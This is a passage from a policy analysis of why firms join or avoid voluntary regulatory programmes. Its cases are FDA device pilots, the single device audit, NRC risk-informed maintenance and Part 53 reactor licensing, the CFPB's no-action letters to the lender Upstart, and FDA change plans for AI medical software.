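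A firm that asks for legal protection might still join without it, since firms can use a consultation to bargain. *Stakeholders seek tweaks to FDA's voluntary improvement program guidance* (Craven, 2022) summarises six comments, most of which were about something other than legal protection. Two firms questioned whether they would get the promised benefits. Becton Dickinson asked whether joining would spare it any inspections, and W. L. Gore complained that in the pilot one FDA reviewer had accepted a simplified form that another had refused for a similar change. Medtronic's comment was closer to the coalition's. The company asked the FDA to make clear that appraisers would not keep the evidence they collected on site. It also warned that a focus on rising scores could discourage firms from looking for their own weaknesses, because a firm's score may fall for a while when it searches in new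 areas.

The FDA issued its final guidance, *Fostering Medical Device Improvement*, in September 2023. It improved the reward for taking part by promising to review certain manufacturing changes in 10 days, down from 14 in the draft. The agency described the data it would receive as "de-identified", but according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the data included scores "by firm name and location". That would not reassure a company worried about being linked to a low score. In a Federal Register notice, the FDA forecast that about 400 sites a year might take part, but this was a planning estimate, not evidence of uptake.

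The FDA's oncology diagnostics pilot aimed to make the tests used in cancer care more reliable, but few of the drug companies it needed, known as sponsors, volunteered. *US FDA Oncology Diagnostics Pilot Is ‘Interim Step’ To Fill VALID Void*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, suggests that sponsors may not have known which test their studies had used, or that the laboratories that ran the tests may have been unwilling to share their data. Only the second reason involves disclosure. A laboratory might have wanted to keep its methods from rivals. It might also have been wary of the FDA, which was then finalising a rule to regulate tests that laboratories develop themselves. Even a sponsor with nothing to hide could not join if the laboratory refused. Offering incentives only to sponsors would not solve that problem, because the laboratory would take a risk without getting any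 of the reward.

### One audit for five countries

The idea behind the 2002 law eventually succeeded in another form. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), an approved outside organisation audits a factory once, and the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the result. The regulators ran a pilot from January 2014 to December 2016 and then made the programme permanent.

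The pilot drew few manufacturers. Forty-five sites had applied by July 2015, and FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Mid-Pilot Status Report* named participation as the main difficulty. The target was about 330 sites by the end of 2016, a tenth of the roughly 3,300 manufacturers with Canadian licences for devices above the lowest risk class. The actual figure was 161, according to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017). That is less than 5 per cent of those manufacturers, even if every site belonged to a different one.

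Canada then made the audit a condition of sale. From January 2019, manufacturers needed it to keep a licence for any device above the lowest risk class. Auditors had visited more than 2,700 sites by the end of 2018, according to *Canada ends transition period to the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* by BSI, which carries out such audits. In the third quarter of 2022, 6,459 sites were participating (Abdoo 2022, *Remarks by Associate Commissioner Mark Abdoo at the MDSAP Forum*). The latest count, from March 2026, is 7,500 sites in 81 countries, with more than 30,000 audits completed (Tarver 2026, *US FDA CDRH Update*).

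### Whether Canada's rule or the savings explain the growth

In 2015, as in 2018, a manufacturer could save by replacing several audits with one, so the savings alone can't explain why participation rose so steeply between those years. A shortage of auditors is not a good explanation for the slow start either, because by the end of 2016 the organisations allowed to carry out the audits already served about 95 per cent of the manufacturers licensed in Canada.

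The timing fits Canada's rule much better, although the early period was not purely voluntary. According to Health Canada's *Notice*, the regulator had said as early as January 2014 that it intended to make the single audit the only route. Manufacturers seem to have paid little attention until it announced a transition plan in December 2015, and most waited longer still. The number of participating sites doubled in the first half of 2017 and reached about 1,800 in 2018. A fixed date brought in many more manufacturers than the distant threat of compulsion had.

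Hamelin's *Status of Transition in Canada* presents a December 2017 Health Canada survey of manufacturers, to which 1,455 companies replied. Of these, 74 per cent intended to move to the single audit, 14 per cent did not, and 12 per cent were unsure. Most of those that did not were small companies. Among the same group, 61 per cent said their Canadian sales were too small to justify the cost, and another 16 per cent cited cost overall. Canadian sales would have mattered less if the savings from combining audits had been enough to justify the move, though a small firm that sells in only one or two countries has few audits to combine.

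The companies largely did what they had said they would, and by December 2018 about 75 per cent of manufacturers had made the change (Jevtic, *MDSAP Transition Update*, 2018). After complaints from industry, Health Canada and its partners had helped by shortening the audits that spring. Some smaller companies reportedly delayed entering the Canadian market or planned to leave it (RAPS, *Canada completes transition to MDSAP*).

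The savings probably still played a part. Abdoo credits both the programme's benefits and the Canadian requirement, and the two are hard to separate. Once a manufacturer had to pay for the audit to sell in Canada, using the same audit for Australia or the United States cost relatively little. The consultancy Emergo by UL explains that the programme's rules require the audit to cover every member country where the manufacturer sells. Using one audit for several markets presumably made compliance easier to accept for large exporters than for the small firms that considered leaving.

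Growth since 2019 is harder to interpret. The number of sites has more than doubled with no new country making the audit compulsory, so some manufacturers may now be joining for the savings. Canada's rule could also explain the growth, because one manufacturer can own several factories. If the 3,300 or so manufacturers licensed in Canada averaged two or three sites each, they could account for all 7,500. Some of the growth may also come from manufacturers that had arranged to complete their first audit during 2019, after the official deadline. The FDA's totals do not show how many sites have owners that sell nothing in Canada, which would be the most useful figure. The evidence therefore supports Canada's rule as the main cause of the surge up to 2019 and leaves the savings as a possible cause of some of the growth since.

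The audit was no longer optional for most of these manufacturers, so the 7,500 sites don't count as voluntary uptake, but they do help show how strong the fear of disclosure is. Companies selling in Canada already had yearly audits, but the new audit gave more regulators, including the FDA, a report they could act on. About three quarters accepted this rather than lose the Canadian market. Those that planned to refuse mostly cited cost, although a company afraid of what an audit would find might not say so in a survey run by its regulator.

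A better test of whether the savings attract manufacturers may be coming. Since February 2026 the FDA's manufacturing rules have incorporated the international standard behind the single audit, which should make it easier to cover American requirements in the same visit. Britain and South Korea have expressed interest in full membership, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026). If they join without making the audit compulsory, manufacturers that sell there but not in Canada will have more to gain from it and still be free to refuse.

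## Nuclear operators and reactor developers who waited for someone else to go first

Some device makers wanted to see how the FDA's inspection programme worked before they joined it. American nuclear operators were similarly cautious, for much longer, about an optional rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, issued in November 2004. The rule let them spend less on maintaining some of their equipment. The NRC first approved a plant to use it in December 2014, and almost two years later no other plant had applied.

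### How the rule works

Plant operators traditionally sort equipment into two groups. Anything the plant relies on to cope with a fixed list of accidents is "safety-related" and gets special treatment, such as stricter quality assurance and maintenance. The rest mostly gets ordinary industrial care. This division takes little account of how much each part contributes to accident risk, so an operator may spend heavily on a valve whose failure would barely raise that risk.

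The optional rule, section 50.69 of the NRC's regulations, adds a second test based on risk. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) sorts each item into one of four classes.

| | The risk analysis shows that it matters for safety | The risk analysis shows that it matters little |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | Keeps its special treatment | The operator may relax the special treatment |
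| Not safety-related | May need more attention than before | Gets ordinary industrial care |

The savings come from the top right-hand class. An operator that wants them goes through four steps.

1. It builds a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how likely various combinations of failures are to cause an accident.
2. It chooses a method for sorting equipment with the model's help.
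3. It applies to amend the plant's licence. The NRC must approve both the model and the sorting method before the operator can use them.
4. It sorts the equipment and decides how to treat the items that matter little.

The NRC doesn't review the new treatment in advance, but its inspectors may look at it later. Skipping the advance review shortens the application, but an operator could win approval, change how it buys and maintains hundreds of parts, and then find that an inspector disagrees. The NRC's *Revise Regulatory Guide 1.201*, a history of the rule up to October 2016, acknowledges that operators needed a predictable regulator. The agency wrote its inspection procedure with the industry's help so that both sides would agree on what counted as acceptable treatment.

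### Ten years to the first approval

| Date | What happened | Plants approved |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | The NRC publishes the rule | 0 |
| April 2006 | The NRC issues a guide to sorting equipment | 0 |
| March 2009 | The NRC finishes reviewing a sorting process that an owners' group had piloted at the Wolf Creek plant | 0 |
| December 2010 | Southern Nuclear says it will apply for two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia, and asks the NRC to waive its review fees | 0 |
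| June 2011 | The NRC grants the waiver | 0 |
| August 2012 | Southern Nuclear applies | 0 |
| December 2014 | The NRC approves the application | 1 |
| October 2016 | No other operator has applied | 1 |

The NRC took more than two years to review Vogtle's application. It had intended to use what it learned to revise its guide, which would have helped the next applicant. Staff later concluded that they could update the guide but recommended against it because no one else had applied. Other operators therefore had an approved example to study but no improved instructions, and they may have been waiting for clearer guidance while the NRC waited for more applicants.

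Operators then began to act together. The industry drafted a standard application, and NRC staff discussed their comments on it at a public meeting in January 2017, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2017). In *EB 17-09*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, called for a coordinated effort in which every site would apply. A companion bulletin, *EB 17-16*, covered how plants would carry out the rule once they had approval. The NRC later reported that the industry planned to "continue to submit applications", but this doesn't show how many plants had adopted the rule or how much they had saved. The NRC's history gives no figure for Vogtle's savings either.

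### What might have ended the wait

Vogtle's approval gave other operators a precedent, but it can't have been enough by itself, since no one followed it for at least 22 months. The standard application template fits the timing better. Operators already knew from Vogtle that the NRC could approve an application, and the template, which NRC staff had commented on, showed them what to write. The industry drafted it to speed up reviews, so it is hard to tell how much operators were responding to the template itself and how much to shorter reviews.

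Pressure on plant finances probably contributed too. The trade association issued its call to apply in a series named "Efficiency Bulletins", so cost-cutting was presumably part of the purpose. Financial pressure would explain why operators wanted the savings more than before, but not why they needed a common template to get them. The NRC notes that operators were also using risk models more for other purposes. A plant that already had a good model could skip much of the first step, and might have applied even without a precedent. It isn't clear from the evidence how much each factor contributed, but the coordinated template has the best support.

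### What the first applicant pays for

The value of waiting, W in the decision formula, can stop a worthwhile programme from starting. As a simplified example, suppose two identical plants can apply for approval in either of two periods. Approval saves a plant $3 million in each period. Every applicant spends $1 million on its own model and paperwork. The first applicant also spends $4 million settling open questions, such as how detailed the model must be. A plant that applies in the second period can copy the answers for free.

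A plant that applies at once spends $5 million to save $6 million, so it gains $1 million. If it lets the other plant go first, it spends $1 million to save $3 million, and gains $2 million. If both wait, neither will ever apply, because an applicant in the second period would spend $5 million to save $3 million.

| | The other plant applies at once | The other plant waits |
|---|---|---|
| Apply at once | Gain $1 million | Gain $1 million |
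| Wait | Gain $2 million | Gain nothing |

(If both apply at once, the example assumes that each pays the full cost of settling the questions.)

Each plant would therefore like to wait, but only if the other goes first. If neither knows what the other will do, waiting is worth $2 million multiplied by the chance that the other applies, so applying and waiting are equally good when that chance is one half. If each plant applies with probability one half, there is a one-in-four chance that both wait and the programme fails.

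The problem gets worse as the number of plants grows, because although there are more potential volunteers, each has more reason to expect that someone else will apply. With 60 plants, applying and waiting are equally good when there is an even chance that at least one of the other 59 will apply. That happens when each plant applies with a probability of only about 1.2 per cent, and the chance that no one applies then rises to almost a half.

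A small doubt about approval is enough to stop every plant from applying. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the NRC refuses the first application after the plant has spent its $5 million. The expected saving falls to $4.8 million, so the first applicant expects to lose $200,000. A plant that waits for the result expects to gain $1.6 million, because it applies only if the first application was approved. With 60 plants, the first applicant's expected loss of $200,000 would prevent an expected gain of about $94 million for the other 59.

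### What a fee waiver does

The NRC charges applicants for the hours its staff spend on a review, so part of the $4 million would go to the regulator. If the NRC waived $1.5 million for the first applicant only, that plant's gain would rise from $1 million to $2.5 million when approval is certain, and going first would be better than waiting. With a one-in-five chance of refusal, the waiver would turn an expected loss of $200,000 into an expected gain of $1.3 million. A plant that expected no one else to volunteer would then apply, but it would still prefer to follow another plant unless the waiver exceeded $1.8 million.

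A discount for every applicant works less well than one for the first applicant only. If all applicants got the same $1.5 million, a plant that went first would gain $2.5 million and one that followed would gain $3.5 million, so waiting would still be worth $1 million more. Since October 2025 the NRC has charged applicants with advanced reactors a lower hourly rate, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank. This falls between the two kinds of discount, because every such applicant gets the lower rate but the first saves more if its review takes more hours.

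Southern Nuclear asked for its waiver when it announced its plan to apply, and applied only after the NRC agreed. That fits the example, though the company might have applied anyway. NRC staff also worked with it on changes to the inspection procedure, an opportunity that later applicants could not get.

The waiver brought in a first applicant but not a second. In the example, followers copy the first applicant's answers for free. If adapting those answers to another plant instead cost $2.5 million, a follower would lose $500,000 and stay out. If a template cut that cost to $500,000, the follower would gain $1.5 million. A regulator that pays for a pilot therefore also has to make the result easy for others to use.

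### Three routes to a reactor licence

Developers of new reactors face a similar choice, but going first should be more attractive to them because much of what a developer learns from its first licence concerns its own design, and it can reuse that work in later projects. Westinghouse, for example, has made the newest reactor at Vogtle the standard reference for its AP1000 design, and expects later licence reviews to focus more on each site. But the first developer under a new set of rules also has to find out how the NRC will interpret them, and its rivals can learn from the answers.

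Before 2026, the NRC had two sets of licensing rules for reactors. Part 50 requires a construction permit and then an operating licence, while Part 52 combines them in a single licence. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the NRC had largely tailored both to large reactors cooled by ordinary water. A developer using a different coolant may have to ask for exemptions from requirements that make no sense for its design. The NRC wrote a third set, Part 53, because Congress told it in 2019 to produce rules for any type of reactor, "for optional use", by the end of 2027.

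The comparison below draws on Facemire (2026), in *New Regulatory Frameworks*, a presentation by a manager at the Nuclear Energy Institute.

| | Part 50 | Part 52 | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Two | One | One or two |
| Best suited to | A design that is still developing | A finished design | A commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water |
| Room to change the design during the project | High | Low | Moderate |
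| Main licensing risk | Trouble at the operating-licence stage, after construction | Changes and required checks during construction | Reviews that are hard to predict while guidance is incomplete |

Most of the prominent developers have started with Part 50. TerraPower applied for a construction permit for its plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 2024 and plans to apply for a Part 50 operating licence by March 2028. X-energy also applied under Part 50 for its four-reactor project at a Dow chemical site in Texas, and NRC staff completed a favourable safety review in October 2026 (*Final Safety Evaluation* (2026)). Deployable Energy plans to use Part 50 for its first commercial microreactor (*Regulatory Engagement Plan*). NuScale had earlier used Part 52 to certify its design. NRC staff finished the design review on schedule in 42 months, but listed design changes during the review among the main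 difficulties.

These choices do not show that developers rejected the finished Part 53, because applicants could not use it until 29 April 2026. TerraPower had applied about two years earlier. Utility Dive reported in 2025 that Oklo, another developer, planned to use the existing routes rather than wait for the new one. A company with a customer and a construction schedule could lose more from delay than it would save from better rules.

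### What developers disliked about the drafts

Developers had been explaining for years why they might not use Part 53. In April 2022 the Nuclear Energy Institute and the US Nuclear Industry Council surveyed 22 developers and power companies, and presented the results at the NRC's *Advanced Reactor Stakeholder Public Meeting* (2022). Of the 21 that answered a question about using the main version of the draft rule, five were likely to use it, eight were not, and eight might use it but wanted other applicants to demonstrate the benefits first. The "likely" category also covered any firm that would take a different route for its first application.

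The undecided firms described the value of waiting. The survey comments included a suggestion that the NRC help one or two applicants with different designs through Part 53, free or for a nominal charge, to set precedents. Some respondents doubted that the new rules would make anyone's first review of a design more efficient.

The firms that were unlikely to use the draft gave other reasons. Some said it would arrive too late for their plans, or that approval under the old rules was all they needed. Others expected more work for the same level of safety. About two thirds of those who rated their concerns were very worried about duplicate programmes, and as many about a design requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Half strongly objected to writing numerical health targets into the rule. But 16 of 20 saw significant benefits in the draft's more flexible approach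 to security.

Two trade groups that wanted changes to the draft ran the survey, and firms that want better terms have a reason to say they will refuse the current ones. But companies were not the only critics. The Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports nuclear power, objected that the draft was twice as long as either existing set of rules, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Breakthrough Institute tells NRC to “go back to the drawing board”* (2022).

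### How the NRC responded

The NRC made few changes at first, and survey respondents were more satisfied with their chances to comment than with the agency's answers. Members of Congress asked for revisions in 2023, and the NRC's commissioners ordered some in 2024. The version published that October dropped the numerical health targets and a second set of requirements that had lengthened the draft. The agency estimated that this version would save $53.6 million to $68.2 million per applicant, counting both the industry's costs and its own, according to Utility Dive.

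In February 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, urged the NRC to go further and search systematically for other burdens to remove, including the radiation-dose requirement and limits on building near towns. A New York state energy agency instead asked the NRC to explain how it would check the quality of applicants' risk models, and to publish detailed reviews of the models so that the public could trust the results.

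The final rule, which the NRC approved in March 2026, met many of the industry's objections. It no longer makes the dose principle a design requirement. In reply to comments, the NRC said its general radiation rules were "sufficient to address radiation protection standards", as quoted in K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear*. The agency also removed a requirement to assess aircraft impacts, allowed reactors near population centres if the benefits justify the risk, and reduced security requirements for plants whose design makes a serious release unlikely even after an attack. Facemire calls the result "mostly positive" but notes that the NRC left some terms unclear, including how many independent layers of protection a plant needs.

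The NRC expects the final rule to save the industry and the agency a total of $152 million to $203 million over 66 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. The estimate is based on the applications the NRC anticipates, so the savings depend on developers choosing the route.

### Who plans to use Part 53

Two companies have publicly said they are using the new route, Part 53. Saltfoss, a Danish developer of floating power plants, expects to be the first to get a licence for an advanced reactor under it, according to World Nuclear News' *Saltfoss targets US licensing for floating power plant* (2026). Thorium Atomics, based in Toronto, has begun preliminary talks with the NRC under the same rules (Nuclear Engineering International). Neither had applied for a licence when it announced its plans. Saltfoss finished its conceptual design only in 2025 and intends to send the NRC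 a plan for their discussions in early 2027. Its reactor uses molten salt, so rules written for water-cooled reactors would suit it badly. Saltfoss also risks little by choosing Part 53 now, since the NRC may have finished more of the guidance before the company applies.

A developer that is ready to apply has better reasons to hesitate. In June 2026 the NRC's guidance on one of the main ways to analyse risk under Part 53 was still an early draft, and the agency had not yet issued its instructions to staff for reviewing applications. Facemire advises companies that need regulatory certainty soon to avoid Part 53, although the trade association had won most of the changes it wanted. Even with burdensome requirements deleted, developers can't know how long a review will take until someone has been through one.

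The alternatives to Part 53 are also changing. In May 2026 the NRC proposed Part 57, a route for very small reactors that could cut licensing to between six and 12 months, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026) describes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* as possibly the most consequential in a generation. A developer that commits to Part 53 today could find that another route has become faster before its review ends.

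The American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC* reports that TerraPower is weighing whether to use Part 53 or Part 57. If it stays with Part 50, it can build on the permit work it has already done. Facemire notes that it is unclear how to move from Part 50 or Part 52 to Part 53, so a company that chose an old route because the new one wasn't ready may find it hard to switch later.

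## AI products that keep changing: a lender's no-action letter and change plans for medical devices

A reactor developer chooses a licensing route only once per project, but a company that sells a machine-learning model may change its product several times a year. If a programme covers only the product described in the company's application, every improvement puts its place in the programme at risk. The lender Upstart gave up a legal protection in 2022, at least partly for this reason. In the same year, Congress created a procedure meant to spare medical device makers a similar problem.

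### A promise not to act

A no-action letter is a regulator's statement that it does not intend to act against a company over a particular product. It does not mean the product is legal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces American consumer finance law, adopted a policy on such letters in 2016, intending them for new products that might benefit consumers but whose legal status was uncertain.

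Upstart received the first letter in September 2017. The company's software decides whether to approve loan applicants and what interest rate to charge them. According to the CFPB's announcement of the letter, the software considers education and employment history as well as the credit scores and income that other lenders use.

The legal doubt came from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. A model that does not use an applicant's race may still reject applicants of one race more often, because its other data differ between groups. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and a lender may have to justify it. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) complained that regulators expected lenders to test for disparate impact but had not said what results would be unacceptable for an AI model.

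In the 2017 letter, CFPB staff wrote that they had "no present intention to recommend" action against Upstart under the Act. This applied only to the model as the company had described it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFPB’s First No-Action Letter* (2017), a law firm's analysis, lists what Upstart had to do in return:

- share the results of its tests for fairness and for access to credit
- tell the CFPB promptly if another authority investigated it or a private party sued it
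- notify the CFPB before it made new variables eligible for use in the model.

Upstart did not appear to belong to any category of company that the CFPB could already supervise, so it accepted oversight it might otherwise have avoided. The letter gave it weak protection in return. Staff could revoke it "at any time" and "for any reason", and if Upstart broke its commitments, they could recommend action over what it had done before the letter. The letter also did not stop state authorities or private plaintiffs from suing. Davis Wright Tremaine called the benefits a "slender reed" and warned other companies that applying would draw the CFPB's attention to a practice that might break the law. Device makers had raised much the same objection to paying for their own inspections.

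Upstart applied anyway, and the letter may have helped it more than the legal terms suggest. In its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025), the CFPB says that other companies had similar models but Upstart became a market leader after receiving the letter. Outsiders seem to have read the letter as an endorsement. Upstart's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in December 2020, about two weeks after the CFPB granted it a second letter. Upstart might have grown as fast without either letter, but one was clearly useful to a young company seeking investors.

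### What Upstart reported

Through the letter, the CFPB also obtained data it would not otherwise have had. Upstart compared its model's decisions with those of a hypothetical traditional model, which used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. The agency published the main results in 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants, and the average annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of a loan, was 16 per cent lower. Approvals rose by between 23 and 29 per cent in every race, ethnicity and sex group that Upstart tested.

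The company gave figures for a second year in its 2020 application. "Near-prime" applicants are those with middling credit scores, between 620 and 660.

| Upstart's model compared with a traditional model | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra approvals, all applicants | 27% | 44% |
| Reduction in APR, all applicants | 3.57 points | 4.79 points |
| Extra approvals, near-prime applicants | 95% | 105% |
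| Reduction in APR, near-prime applicants | 5.42 points | 6.93 points |

These are large differences, but Upstart ran the comparisons itself and the CFPB did not repeat them. Upstart also built the traditional model, so the size of the gain depends on how well that model represents what other lenders do.

The model's fairness is more doubtful. The 2019 results showed no disparities that required further analysis under Upstart's agreement with the CFPB. But the next year two advocacy groups reported that the model's use of educational data disadvantaged graduates of historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions, according to Consumer Federation of America's *The Stakes of Halting CFPB Supervision* (2025). Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine the model. The monitor found "statistically and practically significant" differences in approval rates that disadvantaged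 Black applicants, and ended its work after failing to agree with Upstart on how to assess compliance. Both findings could be correct, because the 2019 tests compared Upstart's model with a traditional one, which may have produced disparities of its own.

### Why Upstart asked to leave

The second letter, issued in November 2020, was to last three years. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020) reports that Upstart agreed to more testing and much more reporting than before. It had to check regularly whether the model was equally accurate for different groups, and look for alternatives that discriminated less. It also had to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to the model.

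Upstart had released nine major versions of its model in six years, or about one every eight months, along with many minor ones. At that rate, a three-year letter would have to cover four or five major versions. Upstart estimated that its model's accuracy advantage over a traditional model had grown by an average of 1.34 per cent a month, so a three-month wait would have meant forgoing a gain of about 4 per cent.

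On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it intended to add a significant number of new variables. The agency wanted time to study them. On 27 May, Upstart asked to shorten the letter's term so that it would expire three days later. The CFPB (2022) treated this as a request to end the letter and granted it on 8 June. Upstart gave up about 18 months of protection.

The two sides gave similar explanations. Upstart said it needed to keep its models accurate "during a period of significant economic change". The CFPB agreed in its order, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), that a proper review "would prevent them from making quick business decisions with regard to its model". The CFPB said it could not simply hurry because the public might think it had endorsed the model, which it never had, so it would need to monitor changes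 more closely if the letter continued. The apparent endorsement that may have made the letter valuable to Upstart also made the CFPB slower to accept changes.

The published condition required Upstart only to give notice, but in practice giving notice led to a wait of unknown length. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in 2017 that this kind of informal oversight could affect how fast Upstart innovated.

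Lock-in may not be the whole explanation. In May 2022 the CFPB announced that it would put less emphasis on agreements with individual companies and called its no-action programme ineffective. Upstart made its request three days later, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. The company may have concluded that the letter was losing its value, or that a third one was unlikely. But if that had been its only concern, it could have kept the letter until it expired in November 2023. Leaving early made sense only if keeping the letter had a drawback, and both sides named delay. The CFPB's loss of interest probably made Upstart less willing to accept that delay.

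Upstart said it would keep testing every update for fairness before using it, but it no longer had to wait for someone else to study the results.

### How many companies received a letter

The CFPB's *Granted applications* lists six no-action letters. Upstart and Bank of America received two each, and J.P. Morgan Chase and the federal housing department received one each. The CFPB also approved three templates that other firms could use to apply. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts the total at 10, perhaps because it counts templates or related approvals.

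The agency was partly responsible for the low number. It designed the 2016 policy to produce at most three letters a year, according to the CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019). In nearly three years it issued only one, to Upstart. Nobody knows how many companies considered applying but didn't, so the six letters don't show how often companies declined.

Still, a law firm wrote in the National Law Review that financial companies were naturally reluctant to approach regulators, and that the CFPB's reputation for preferring enforcement made them more so. The firm also considered the CFPB's letters less reliable than those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC has issued scores of no-action letters a year for decades, so companies do ask for them when they trust the agency.

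In 2019 the CFPB tried to earn that trust by having letters come from the agency itself instead of its staff, so that one group of officials could not easily reverse what another had promised. It also dropped the statement that it could revoke a letter at any time for any reason. The other five letters all came after the agency proposed these changes. But it had also stopped limiting the number of letters, so greater trust is only one possible cause of the increase.

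The policy then proved unreliable. The CFPB (2022) rescinded it from 30 September 2022, partly to save resources, and issued a stricter one in January 2025. In May 2025 it withdrew that policy too, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". A company that wanted three years of protection would have relied on a programme whose latest version lasted four months.

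The January 2025 policy would also have made lock-in worse. A letter would have lapsed automatically if the company changed its product so much that it no longer matched the description in its application, unless the CFPB approved an amendment. The agency said it added this rule because some companies had negotiated a letter for one product and then materially changed it. The concern is fair, because a promise based on tests of one model should not automatically protect a different one. But a company that often retrains its model would have had to keep asking whether it was still protected. It would also have gained less from a letter than Upstart did, because the CFPB would have invited its competitors to apply and forbidden it to advertise the letter.

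Companies would have little reason to want a no-action letter in 2026, even if the CFPB offered them again. The agency used to carry out several hundred on-site examinations a year but carried out none in 2025, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide. Because the agency seldom acts against companies, a letter would give a lender little extra protection, and states and customers could still sue.

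### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical device makers have a similar difficulty with the FDA. They must normally file a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining software can alter every result it gives, so a maker that wants to retrain regularly may have to file repeatedly or leave an older, less accurate version in use.

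In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which settles the terms of future changes before the maker carries them out. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later. A plan is optional, and the maker submits it with the application for the device. It has three parts:

1. a description of the changes the maker intends to make
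2. a protocol for making and testing them, including the data the maker will use and the results an update must achieve
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control the risks.

If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release any update that fits the description and passes the tests, without filing a new application. Any other update goes through the ordinary procedure.

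Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The approved version detects 92 per cent of bleeds and correctly clears 90 per cent of scans that show none. The company plans to retrain the software twice a year on scans from more hospitals. It promises to test every update on 2,000 scans it has never used for training, and to release the update only if neither figure falls and the software does not get worse for any age group or make of scanner.

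| Update | Bleeds detected | Clear scans correctly cleared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on scans from ten more hospitals | 94% | 91% | The company may release it at once |
| Adjusted to miss fewer bleeds | 97% | 86% | The company needs a new application, because the second figure fell |
| Extended to detect tumours as well | 94% | 91% | The company needs a new application, because the software has a new purpose |

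The second update might be better for patients, since a missed bleed can be fatal and a false alarm may take only a few minutes of a doctor's time. The plan doesn't allow it because the company did not foresee wanting to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer bleeds. A change plan reduces lock-in only for changes the maker can predict, and the maker may also need the FDA's agreement to alter the plan.

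### Which makers lose by declining

Some device makers have no use for a change plan. A company that intends to sell the same software for years would waste money writing one. Others expect to make only minor changes, which do not require a new application.

Suppose a plan costs $200,000 to write, test and discuss with the FDA, and each application it avoids would have cost $150,000 in fees, staff time and delay. A maker that expects no significant changes would lose $200,000 by including a plan. With one change it would lose $50,000, and with two it would gain $100,000. But the plan avoids applications only for the changes it covers, so a maker that expects five updates and can describe only one of them in advance would still lose $50,000.

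This makes raw counts of plans misleading. Suppose 100 makers apply to the FDA, 12 include a plan, and 70 have no changes in mind. Uptake is 12 per cent among all applicants but 40 per cent among the 30 that could benefit, and only 18 makers have turned down a plan they might have used.

By January 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, many of them before the 2022 law and nearly all before the final guidance, which was then a month old. A low share of devices with change plans would therefore be weak evidence that makers dislike the plans. A better measure would be the share of recent applicants that expected to retrain their software but did not include a plan. This cannot be calculated from the total number of authorised devices.

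Makers in that position could have several motives. A plan gives the FDA more to question, which might delay the first approval, and a small company may care more about reaching the market this year than about avoiding another application next year. It may not yet know which changes its customers will want. It may also be waiting to see how strictly the FDA inspects updates made under other companies' plans, as nuclear operators did with the optional maintenance rule. The first two motives would persist however well the FDA ran the scheme, but the third should weaken as more makers gain experience with plans.

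### Whether a change plan would have kept Upstart

A change plan might have covered Upstart's new variables. In 2020, the company could have promised to add only variables that passed certain fairness tests, and the CFPB could have agreed not to delay those variables. Upstart was already testing each update, so the extra work might have been small.

The hard part of a change plan for Upstart would have been agreeing on what counted as a pass. For the brain-scan software, doctors can establish which scans show a bleed, and the company and the FDA can then negotiate how accurate the software must be. Upstart had no such standard. It had applied for a no-action letter because regulators would not say which results were acceptable, and it later failed to agree with its own monitor on how to judge them. The CFPB would have had to decide what was acceptable before approving a plan, whereas a no-action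 letter appealed to both sides because it let them postpone that decision.

Frontier developers have usually avoided the problem by keeping the right to revise their safety frameworks, but a regulator can rely less on a promise the company is free to rewrite. A change plan would bind developers more firmly and still let them release new models quickly, provided they and the regulator could agree on the tests beforehand. For capabilities that no one yet knows how to measure well, developers would be closer to Upstart's position than to the brain-scan company's.

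## Genetically modified crops: a voluntary review that almost every developer used

In the United States, nearly every developer of a genetically modified (GM) food crop has consulted the FDA, although no law requires it. This is the same agency that struggled to persuade device makers to volunteer for inspections. Unlike Upstart's lending model, a GM crop stays much the same once it is on sale, so its developer can consult the regulator once instead of after every update.

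### How a consultation works

The FDA published its policy on GM foods in May 1992, when the first ones were close to the market. It decided to regulate them under the same law as any other food, which makes the developer responsible for safety and usually requires no approval in advance. If a crop contains a new substance that differs significantly from those already in food, however, that substance may count as a food additive, which needs the FDA's approval before sale. The agency also said it expected developers to consult it before selling a GM food, as food companies had generally done with new technologies.

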